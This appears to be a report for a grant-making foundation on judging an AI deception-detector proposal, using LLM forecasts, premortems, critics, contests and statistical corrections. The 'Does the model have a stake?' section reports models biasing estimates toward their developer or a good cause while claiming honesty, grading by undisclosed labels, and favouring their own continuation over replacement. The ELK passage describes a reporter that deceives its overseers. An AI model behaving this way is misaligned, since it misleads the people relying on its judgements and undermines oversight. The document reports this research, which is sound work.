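Published ideas are an unusual sample, because researchers seldom publish the ones that fail. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested the system on 33 comparisons from the study in which AI-written ideas lost their lead once people carried them out. It was right on 21 of them. Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve. Some deliberate attempts to mislead the system, such as adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea, hardly affected its accuracy, but it slightly favoured longer and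 more complicated ideas.

Later work suggests that training matters more than model size. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards for *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026). A small fine-tuned model picked the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Before fine-tuning, the same small model was right less than a third of the time. A version that also explained its choices got 71.4%, and a funder might accept the lower accuracy to get reasons it can check. But the pairs left out near-ties, and the main test used ideas from the same years as the training data, so it didn't really test forecasting.

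### Current models and AI experiments

Today's models do much better, even without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, 2026) had models suggest 288 changes to machine-learning programs, tested the changes, and asked five models to predict each new score from the code and the idea. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas, Fable 5.1 for 78% and GPT-6 Astra for 76%. Opus 5.5's predictions explained 49% of the variation in results (*R*² = 0.49). Under a simple statistical model, the idea it ranks highest would therefore give roughly 70% of the gain from the best idea.

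The 82% probably overstates accuracy on grant applications. In half of the cases, Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would make the score worse, and such changes are often easy to recognise. The foundation would probably see few of these easy cases, because every applicant is trying to succeed. Accuracy also varied by task, from an *R*² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments to 0.39 on identifying dog breeds.

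The foundation should shrink Opus 5.5's predictions of improvement slightly. The figures that Bansal and colleagues report imply that when the model predicted an improvement of one standard deviation, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8 (0.49 / 0.61). The researchers also conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. Any sensible forecaster who is unsure will show this pattern, because the biggest results are partly luck. It is not a reason to enlarge predictions, because a funder starts with the prediction and needs to estimate the result.

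Models can also choose experiments well. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave language models and 24 human researchers the same AI research problems. Both groups decided which experiments to run but wrote no code, and another AI program ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time and at about a thirtieth of the cost. The plausible range for its advantage in computing time was 1.15 to 4.37 times.

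Those problems came with a quick, reliable score, and the foundation has no such score for detecting strategic deception. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, roughly halved, though four problems are too few to be sure. The best human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any smaller improvements. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether its result was due to chance.

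Outside computing, the models' biggest weakness was in judging which results they could predict. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models and a group of human experts to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time and the experts about 20%. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered impossible to answer without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated a question. The best of these models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are now about a year old, and newer ones may be better at judging predictability.

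### Predicting social science experiments

Models have done better at predicting how people behave. Bickley, an economics researcher, describes a *Nature* study led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar that used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments with 469 measured effects. The researchers had the model answer as a range of Americans would after reading each version of an experiment's materials, rather than give an expert opinion, and then compared the simulated answers.

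In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues found that a language model's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version of the paper gave the correlation as 0.85. The correlation stayed high for studies that were unpublished when the model's training ended. But the model systematically exaggerated the effects, as human forecasters often do. On 15 megastudies, the correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled experts.

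Forecasts can also correlate highly with results because some distinctions are easy to predict. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts of how people react to colleagues who express anger. GPT-4's combined forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, against 0.87 for 119 researchers and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. Most of the high correlation for GPT-4 and the researchers came from differences between the six traits that participants rated, such as warmth and dominance, and it is easy to guess that angry people seem less warm. The study's main question was whether anger harms women more than men, and the researchers had expected more gender bias than the experiment reliably found.

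Kolluri, Wu and colleagues improved predictions for unseen studies by fine-tuning models on 2.9 million answers from 210 earlier experiments (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*). A foundation funding a campaign for compulsory audits could use such a model to compare draft messages to voters. It would help little in judging the detector, since simulating ordinary people doesn't reveal what happens inside an AI model.

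### Agreeing with experts and being right

A model that matched every five-person vote in Wen's comparison would have been right only 48.9% of the time. SaferAI's figure of 6% also measures only agreement, in this case with nine experts, and nobody knows the true probabilities they were estimating. Expert panels can also disagree with each other. In an earlier study of AI-assisted malware that Lorenz and Fritz repeated, two groups of experts differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one group, so it can't have been close to the other.

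Most evidence on grant applications measures only how closely models agree with reviewers. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had models score 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the average reviewer score. Its correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, not far below the 0.24 between one reviewer and another.

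Gemma did worse at matching the scores of the final funding panels' members. Its correlation with individual members was 0.14, while the members' correlation with each other was 0.38. The comparison is a little unfair to Gemma because the members had seen the reviewers' scores and comments, which would have pushed their own scores closer together. The models also saw only two sections of each application, and confidentiality rules limited the researchers to fairly small models that could run offline. A current frontier model might agree with reviewers much more, but the foundation still wouldn't know whether the model or the reviewers could pick successful projects.

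### Memory, roles and wording

A model may appear to predict a result that it has read. Lorenz and Fritz checked for this by asking the models to recall scores on one benchmark without any briefing. The errors were about three to four times as large as the panel's, so memory alone didn't explain the panel's accuracy. A foundation that tests a model on old grants should use ones whose results came out after the model's training ended, and turn off its web search so that it can't look up the grantees' papers.

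Giving copies of one model different job titles doesn't make them independent. In the ransomware study, first-round estimates differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between roles on the same model, and by 4.8 points between different models given the same role. After the mediator's summary, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. On the malware questions, replacing the five specialists with five identical superforecasters changed the panel's average by 3 points or less.

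A funder that asks one model to play five different experts gets something close to one opinion, so agreement among the five shouldn't reassure anyone. The funder would learn more by asking models from three companies, though these may have learned the same mistakes from the same papers.

Wording can matter more than roles. In the ransom example, rewording changed most of the starting figures by a factor of three. The foundation can guard against this by asking each question in several ways and averaging the answers, as Thelwall and colleagues did with ten prompts for each application. When comparing two proposals, it should also reverse their order, as Wen and colleagues did. If a small change in wording moves the estimate from 30% to 50%, the question probably needs rewriting, because averaging would only hide the ambiguity.

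### Does the model have a stake?

A model judging a proposed detector may have a conflict of interest, because the detector would monitor models like it and its developer might have a rival product. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, show that such interests can affect a model's answers. They asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, while mentioning that the user might invest in a particular company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias in their forecasts.

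In another test, users asked how many spots there are on all living giraffes and promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. In one answer, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and worked down to 36 million, just below the 40 million threshold for the good donation, while insisting that it was being honest. This bias may be a bigger risk for the foundation than company loyalty. Every safety proposal is presented as a way to prevent harm, so a model that favours good causes could rate all of them too highly.

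Labels also affected grading when Betley and colleagues gave coding agents a file of answers that all came from one model but carried different models' names. The agents gave higher scores to answers labelled with a more capable model's name, and mostly didn't mention using the names. Telling them to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

There is also evidence that models show something like self-interest. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide on the same software upgrade in two roles, as the system facing replacement and as its proposed successor. The role affected the models' decisions, and their excuses were clearest when the upgrade was less than 2% better.

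Other tests found no such bias. Bansal and colleagues found that models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than other models were. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), researchers replaced one of three AI judges whenever it came from the same company as the model being assessed. The share of behaviour judged safe changed by at most two percentage points, which could be chance. However, one judge's bias might not have shown with two other judges on the panel.

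None of these studies asked models to judge safety proposals. The foundation can run a small test by submitting the same application to a model several times with one detail changed. The detector would monitor Claude in one version, monitor GPT in another, and catch faults in factory robots in a third. If the model's estimate of the chance of success changes when the technical problem hasn't, the foundation should leave that model off the panel.

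### How a foundation could use models

Before using a model to assess a proposal, the foundation needs either the applicants' consent to enter their unpublished method into a company's model or a model it can run offline. Reviewers who use a model may also be breaking the rules. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) notes that policy increasingly allows applicants to use generative AI but still forbids reviewers from doing so.

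The foundation should then test the models on its own past decisions. It would give them the original applications, without names or results, and ask how likely each project was to reach its main milestone. It can compare the answers with what happened, with the original reviewers' scores, and with a simple equal-weight formula like the one at the start of this section. If the models don't predict better than the formula, the formula is the better choice because it runs in a spreadsheet and is cheaper and easier to explain.

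A small foundation won't have enough results to conclude firmly whether a model can pick the better of two projects. Distinguishing a model that is right 65% of the time from a coin toss would take about 85 independent pairs of projects. Fourteen finished grants make 91 pairs, but each grant appears in 13 of them, so they count for much less than 91 independent pairs. Funders could pool their records, but until they do, the test can only rule out very bad models.

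The safest use for a model that passes is screening, provided that people check the rejections. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes how the Spanish funder La Caixa does this. A model flags the weakest applications, two experts quickly read each one, and the funder rejects a flagged application without full review only if both experts agree that it is weak.

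The experts' check is worthwhile. Suppose a model's scores have a correlation of 0.26 with reviewers' average scores, as Gemma's did, and the foundation automatically rejects the fifth of 800 applications that the model scored lowest. Assuming normal distributions, it would lose about seven of the 80 applications that reviewers would have rated highest, compared with 16 if it rejected a fifth at random.

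Models can also look for objections to the applications that remain. The foundation could ask each model for the simplest rival method, the closest earlier project, and the passage in the application that most weakens its case. An officer can check in minutes whether the earlier project exists and whether the model has interpreted the passage correctly, whereas a wrong probability is hard to spot. The objection that the pilot used only role-played lies, if true, would be more useful to the foundation than an estimate of 34%.

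The foundation should have a person investigate when models disagree with each other or with a human reader. For example, if models from different companies give the detector 20% and 55%, one figure is below the 40% the foundation needs and the other is above it. The foundation should also ask its experts whether anyone could know the answer without trying the method, a judgement that experts but not models could make in Sehwag's study. If the experts think nobody could, the foundation should consider paying for a pilot.

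A foundation that asks experts to review the applications on which models disagree should also send them a few randomly chosen applications on which all the models agreed. Models that learned from the same papers can make the same mistakes, and checking only the disagreements would miss them.

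## Red-teaming a proposal

So far the foundation has asked people and models how likely the detector is to work. In red-teaming, it asks them to find ways the detector fails. This difference matters most when they don't find any.

McDermott (2023) describes a class in which the psychologist Gary Klein gave people time to read the agenda, then asked for comments on the plan, and nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events but had not mentioned them, and only later realised that the silence was part of the lesson.

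Suppose there is a 50% chance that the detector project has a fatal flaw. A critic with two days, the pilot data and a reason to look would find it 80% of the time. Someone who skims the application would mention it 10% of the time. If the critic finds nothing, the chance of a fatal flaw drops to 17%, but if the skimmer mentions nothing, it drops only to 47%. Before counting silence in a project's favour, the foundation should ask what the critic read, how long they spent on it and what they would have lost by objecting.

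### The premortem

In a premortem, people assume that a project has already failed and explain why. Collins, in *The premortem*, gives Klein's steps:

1. Someone briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Everyone writes down, alone, every reason they can think of, including those they would normally keep quiet about out of politeness.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason. They keep going round until the list is complete.
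5. The project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

People who object to a plan can look disloyal, but once the leader has told the team to assume the project has failed, explaining why is just part of the exercise. In one of Klein's examples, a team member who had been silent until then said that some software for planning air campaigns wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

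Premortems are also quick. EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, reports that teams identified up to 60 risks and planned responses in about half a day. The report is based on practitioners' experience, without a control group.

### What the experiments found

In a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, participants produced about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had already happened. Klein cited the experiment in *Performing a Project Premortem* when he made the usual claim for premortems, that this exercise "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". But as Collins points out, the researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good, so the extra objections a critic lists after a premortem may be bad ones.

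In later experiments, premortems have fairly consistently made people less confident. Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak. According to Collins, the premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among 53 students who assessed a university's plan to make everyone change their email passwords. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no clear difference between groups and individuals, though it could easily have missed one with so few people.

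Lower confidence is only an improvement if people were too confident to begin with, and checking that requires comparing forecasts with results. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) did this with 481 American lawyers. Each lawyer chose a real case, named the minimum result that would count as a win and gave the probability of achieving it. A randomly chosen group first wrote down why they might fail. The lawyers were overconfident overall, and writing down the reasons didn't improve their calibration.

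This was a weaker exercise than a premortem, because the lawyers considered how they might fail instead of assuming they already had. But many funders ask for "risks to the project" on their forms in much the same way. Students in an earlier study had become more realistic after listing reasons they might do badly in an exam, but Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) failed to replicate the result in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*.

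The best evidence that premortems find better objections comes from Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan*, in which 101 experienced programme managers and engineers reviewed a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find risks, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel then scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. The plan came from a real project, so the panel could also check which teams had foreseen the surprises that happened. Gallop reports that the premortem beat brainstorming on three of the study's tests, and according to Collins, the premortem teams found more of the real surprises. There were at most 25 teams, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

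Finding a risk doesn't mean anyone deals with it. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four experiments with 2,345 people who made sports predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident, but they blamed more of the failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. They were no more likely than the others to do anything to improve their results.

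In another encouraging study, 52 Army cadets planned and carried out timed field exercises in teams. They committed fewer fouls with a premortem than with standard military planning, and took no longer. But a field exercise lasts minutes or hours, and the same people plan it and carry it out, so acting on a warning is easier than in a two-year grant.

A foundation should therefore use a premortem to collect objections, and shouldn't treat the drop in everyone's confidence as evidence about the detector. If the applicants run the premortem themselves, the foundation should ask that at least half of the reasons they give for failure be about their own choices. Otherwise they may write that a lab refused them access and leave out that they tested the detector on the wrong lies.

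### Assigned and authentic dissent

A devil's advocate is someone the group appoints to argue against the plan, whatever they privately think. The foundation would pick someone who hasn't worked on the application, give them a day with it and have them write the strongest case for rejection. The advocate would present this case before anyone votes, and the officer who favours the project would have to reply in writing.

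In 1990, Schwenk pooled the laboratory experiments on devil's advocacy and found that groups with an assigned critic made better decisions than groups given only an expert's recommendation, which suggests that having a critic is better than having none.

A person who really disagrees seems to be better still. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of the devil's advocate, including one known to believe the case they had been told to argue. Groups produced more original solutions when the dissent was sincere. A companion experiment suggested that a devil's advocate can backfire, because people responded by thinking of more arguments for the view they already held. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found that real disagreement also did more than an appointed critic to stop groups from looking mainly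 for information that supported their first choice.

Colleagues can dismiss an assigned critic's points as part of the role, and the critic will stop arguing when the meeting ends. Someone who really thinks the detector is a waste of money will keep responding to each reply. But these experiments used small groups on short tasks, and none of them tracked the outcome of a funding decision. The foundation should spend an hour looking for a sincere opponent and appoint a devil's advocate only if it can't find one.

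### Paid critics and prize contests

Even a sincere opponent needs a reason to spend two days on somebody else's proposal. The foundation could pay a flat fee of $4,000, plus a bonus if an objection changes the design or stops the grant. Since the bonus gives the critic a reason to exaggerate, someone without a stake in the outcome should decide whether the objection qualifies for it.

In a prize contest, the funder publishes its reasoning, says what kind of error it wants to hear about, names the judges and pays for the best criticisms. A contest reaches people the funder has never heard of. But if entering takes two days, worth $4,000, and an entrant has a 10% chance of winning $20,000, the expected prize is only $2,000. Entrants will therefore tend to be people with spare time or a strong prior interest, as with an open call. The proposal also has to be public, so a contest can't be used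 if the proposed method is dangerous to circulate.

The best-known contest of this kind in AI safety worked the other way round, with outsiders submitting proposals for the organisers to break. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research, offered up to $50,000 for ways of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows. ARC's example was an AI that guards a diamond and can detect when a thief has tampered with the camera. Developers would train a "reporter" to answer questions about what the AI knows. But a reporter could do as well in training as an honest one by giving whatever answers a person watching the camera would believe, and would then report that the stolen diamond was safe.

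ARC's researchers tested each approach by looking for a counterexample, a conceivable situation in which the training would produce the misleading reporter. They received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, but nobody won the full $50,000. Many of the winning ideas had known counterexamples, but ARC rewarded them because they were new or led the researchers to think of a new objection.

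A counterexample only had to be conceivable. That standard suits theorists looking for a method that works in the worst case, but a foundation that adopted it would never fund anything. The form of the criticism is still worth copying. A critic who only says "I'm not convinced" gives the four applicants nothing specific to address. If the critic describes a lie that the detector would miss and explains why, the applicants can try to fix the detector or show that the critic is wrong.

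Criticism has changed how a funder allocates money. In 2022, the Happier Lives Institute pointed out that GiveWell's estimate for deworming programmes ignored evidence that the gains in income fade over the years. GiveWell accepted the point and estimated that it would have given deworming $2 million to $8 million less, out of about $55 million, if it had made the correction earlier. It then launched the Change Our Mind Contest, with a top prize of $20,000, to attract more such criticism. The deworming critique worked because GiveWell had published its calculation, so an outsider could find the faulty assumption and GiveWell could recalculate.

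### Opponents who agree on a test

Critics and applicants can exchange replies for months without settling anything. In an adversarial collaboration, they design a test together instead:

1. Each side restates the other's position until the other accepts the summary.
2. They look for a result that they would predict differently.
3. They agree on who will run the test, what will count as a pass and how far each result should move them.
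4. A neutral person holds them to it.

Kahneman and Klein wrote their joint paper on intuition in this spirit. The Forecasting Research Institute made a much larger attempt with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Eleven were concerned domain experts and eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

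The two groups' estimates hardly moved. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The arguments had even less effect than these changes suggest, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be why the disagreement persisted.

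One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Popular topics such as AI's near-term effect on the economy were poor cruxes. A better one for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

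Much of the dispute was about timing. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics' median probability of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450, so a test that ends in 2030 could do little to settle their disagreement about timing.

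The foundation's dispute is narrower, and the two sides don't have to agree on a probability. Suppose the applicants give their project a 60% chance of success and a critic gives it 10%. Both agree to run the three-month pilot on unfamiliar lies and accept the pass rates assumed earlier, 90% for good projects and 10% for bad ones.

| | Applicants | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 60% | 10% |
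| If the detector passes | 93% | 50% |
| If it fails | 14% | 1% |

If the detector passes, both sides' estimates are above the 40% the foundation needs, and if it fails, both are below it. They would still disagree by 43 points after a pass, but they would agree on whether to make the grant. The hard part is getting them to accept the same pass rates. A critic who thinks the test lies are role-play won't agree that 90% and 10% are right, so the two sides should choose the lies together before anyone runs the detector.

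### When the critic can't show the evidence

An outside critic often depends on the organisation under review for information. AI developers' risk reports show how this dependence affects criticism. The reports make claims about safety and are not grant proposals, but critics of both have to challenge an argument whose author holds most of the evidence.

METR (2026) reviewed a February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the conclusion but thought the report's evidence didn't support it. Part of the case relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". These objections are useful because the company could check each one and correct the report.

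Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had narrower access for their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but removed nothing.

METR's evaluators saw far more material for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes Anthropic's early warning threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. The public August report put the speed-up below a factor of two, but the private version described exceeding two as plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Brinsa also reports that METR calculated from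 the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

No reader of the public report could have found the 1.97, which is a good argument for giving critics access. But the public can't check most of what METR did with that access. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

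Secrecy made METR's conclusion harder to debate, even if the redactions were justified. Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord read the published test scores as showing progress 1.4 times as fast as before, not twice as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the only part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. Ord could criticize only the published evidence, and Shlegeris couldn't point readers to the rest.

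Days later, Anthropic announced in a financial filing that it had crossed its threshold, based on the overall pace of progress and what it expected from future models. METR's review may have contributed, but McCandlish had already said the company was preparing its own analysis.

The foundation can settle these terms before it hires a critic. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and any critic should insist on at least the same right. For the detector, the critic also needs the raw transcripts from the pilot. A critic who has seen only the 95% figure can't tell whether the lies were role-play, so the foundation can't infer anything if the critic doesn't raise that problem. As with the briefing, the applicants may correct facts but not soften the verdict.

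### A premortem of the detector project

Suppose the foundation's officer gathers two colleagues, the sincere critic and the engineer who runs monitoring at an AI developer. The officer tells them, "It's March 2029. We spent the two million dollars and the detector is useless. What happened?" They write for ten minutes and read out their reasons, which the officer sorts into three groups.

If a fatal objection is true, the project isn't worth funding and nobody can fix it at a reasonable price. A repairable objection calls for a change to the plan. An untestable objection might be true, but no affordable test could settle it before the foundation has to decide.

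| Why the project failed | Kind of objection | What the foundation does now |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions caught just as many lies | Fatal | Tries both methods on the same transcripts |
| Another lab had nearly finished the same detector | Fatal | Phones the labs most likely to know |
| The pilot's lies were all role-play | Repairable | Pays for the harder pilot before the full grant |
| The detector slowed every reply too much | Repairable | Asks the engineer for a limit and makes it a milestone |
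| The lead researcher left for an AI company | Repairable | Asks who else could run the project |
| The models of 2029 lied without leaving a recognisable trace | Untestable | Asks the experts how likely this is |

The officer should check the fatal objections first, since there's no point in repairing a project that turns out to be unnecessary. These objections may be wrong. For example, a reviewer may object that another lab is already doing the work. If the officer calls and learns that the lab gave up a year ago, that objection no longer applies, but the foundation should then find out why the lab gave up.

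The foundation may have to reclassify an objection as repairable or fatal once it learns how much the repair would cost. If collecting trustworthy examples of lying would cost $100,000, the role-play problem is repairable. If it would cost $3 million, the problem is fatal to a $2 million project, although a funder might want to pay for the collection as a separate project. Repairs can also fail, so a plan that needs several of them is less likely to succeed.

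The foundation should estimate the probability that an untestable objection is correct, rather than reject the project over it or ignore it because nobody can prove it. Suppose the project would otherwise have a 50% chance of success, and the experts think there is a one-in-four chance that the models of 2029 will lie without any detectable sign in their internal activity. If that would make the detector useless, the project's chance of success falls to 37.5%, just below the 40% line. The same objection applies to every detector that reads a model's internal activity, so it can't help the foundation choose between two of them, but it is a reason to compare both with a different kind of project.

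### When criticism goes wrong

Some critics find a fatal flaw in almost every proposal. Suppose a critic finds fatal flaws in 90% of projects that would fail and 80% of those that would succeed. If this critic condemns a project with a 30% chance of success, the chance falls only to 28%. The foundation can test for this by also giving the critic an old proposal that went on to succeed, with the names and results removed. If the critic condemns both with equal confidence, the foundation should use the critic's specific points and ignore the verdict.

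New ideas are especially vulnerable to harsh reviews. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues had 142 researchers evaluate 15 medical research proposals. The evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. The study had no results to compare the scores with, so some of the low scores may have been deserved. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2022), Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues found that reviewers who saw colleagues' scores lowered their own more in response to lower scores than they raised them in response to higher ones. One harsh critic in a group can therefore lower everyone else's scores. The officer should collect a separate written case for the project before the premortem and have people score the project privately afterwards.

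Criticism can also become a formality. If the foundation has already told the applicants to expect the money, a premortem the following week will produce a list of risks that doesn't affect the decision. The foundation should hold the premortem while it can still refuse the grant. If a year of red-teaming hasn't changed a single grant or plan, it probably isn't worth the half-days it takes.

For each objection that could change the decision, the officer should assign someone to answer it by a set date before the vote. Otherwise, even good objections may go unanswered, because with 60 risks on a list, everyone can assume that somebody else is dealing with the important ones. The answer can be a change to the plan, evidence that the critic is wrong, or a signed statement that the foundation accepts the risk. The critic should see the answer and have one chance to reply, because they are the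 most likely to notice if it misses the point.

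## Turning the assessments into a decision

By now the foundation has estimates from its panel, a few more from language models, and written answers to the objections from the premortem. Simply averaging the estimates and funding the detector if the result is above 40% would treat experts who share a mistake as if they were independent, and would ignore the possibility that the best-looking proposal may have been overrated.

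### How many experts a panel is worth

Averaging helps less when experts share errors, and a simple formula shows how much less. If each of *n* experts is equally accurate and any two experts' errors have a correlation of *r*, the panel is worth this many independent experts:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten experts whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones (10 / 5.5). The relevant correlation is between their errors rather than their answers, since experts can also agree because they are all right.

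As the panel grows, the equivalent number of independent experts approaches 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a hundred experts are worth slightly less than two independent ones. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives such limits and shows that the value of each added source can fall very quickly. Six experts whose errors correlate at only 0.2 are worth three independent ones, so a small, varied panel can be more informative than a hundred detector builders.

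Nobody knows *r* for a new panel, but the foundation can ask what each estimate is based on. If four people cite the same experiment, a flaw in it will probably make all four estimates wrong.

Close agreement among a panel's members doesn't show that the panel is reliable. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, warns that when forecasters are alike, the spread of their answers can considerably understate the uncertainty. If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance between their answers to one question is on average only half the variance of their errors, because the other half is shared by all of them.

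### Why the best-looking proposal disappoints

A funder that picks the highest of many estimates will tend to pick one that is too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example with three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is right on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever chooses it should expect to be disappointed by that much. If reviewers' errors had a standard deviation of $2 million, the expected disappointment would be $1.7 million. The expected disappointment shrinks when the options' true values are further apart.

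The correction is to pull each estimate towards the average proposal. The foundation multiplies the gap between the estimate and that average by:

prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

The prior variance measures how much proposals' true values differ, and the error variance measures how far the estimates miss them.

Say the average application to the foundation would lose $1 million after costs, and true values vary around that with a standard deviation of $1 million. The panel estimates that the detector would gain $2 million, which is $3 million better than average. In millions of dollars, the prior variance is 1, and the error variance for a single reviewer is 4. The corrected value depends on who made the estimate:

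| Reviewers | Worth this many independent ones | Factor | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.20 | −$400,000 |
| Ten, errors correlated at 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.31 | −$60,000 |
| Ten, independent | 10 | 0.71 | +$1.14 million |

The same $2 million estimate justifies a grant only if the ten reviewers are independent. A foundation that assumed they were, and estimated the error from how much they disagreed, would use a factor of 0.83 and expect to gain $1.5 million.

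If every proposal's reviews were equally reliable, the correction would lower the number worth funding without changing their order. It can change the order when some estimates are more reliable than others. A proposal that one reviewer estimates at $4 million above average ends up $800,000 above average, while one that ten independent reviewers estimate at $2 million above average ends up $1.4 million above.

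The weak point is the prior variance, which most funders would have to guess. If it were 4 instead of 1, the corrected estimate from the ten correlated reviewers would be a gain of about $940,000, and the foundation would fund the detector. A single prior variance may also be wrong for a field where a few projects are worth far more than the rest, because the correction then shrinks a real breakthrough's score as heavily as a lucky one. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a more flexible model for picking winners from many experiments, which can shrink some results more than others. A small foundation could instead estimate roughly how much the results of its past grants varied, and check whether doubling or halving that figure would change its decision.

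### When the panel splits

If the experts interpreted the question the same way, know the same facts and still disagree, the foundation has to decide whether broad support matters more than strong support from one expert.

The best evidence on overruling reviewers' average scores comes from ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research. Outside experts score each proposal, but a programme director recommends what to fund. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined 1,216 proposals with an average of three reviews each. About half of the projects the agency funded would have been rejected if it had funded the proposals with the highest average scores. Directors tended to choose proposals that at least one reviewer rated highly, even if another reviewer gave them a low score.

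Among 165 completed projects, those with low average scores did about as well as the others at producing publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest. Projects with an especially harsh reviewer were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application, but this was one of 15 comparisons, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

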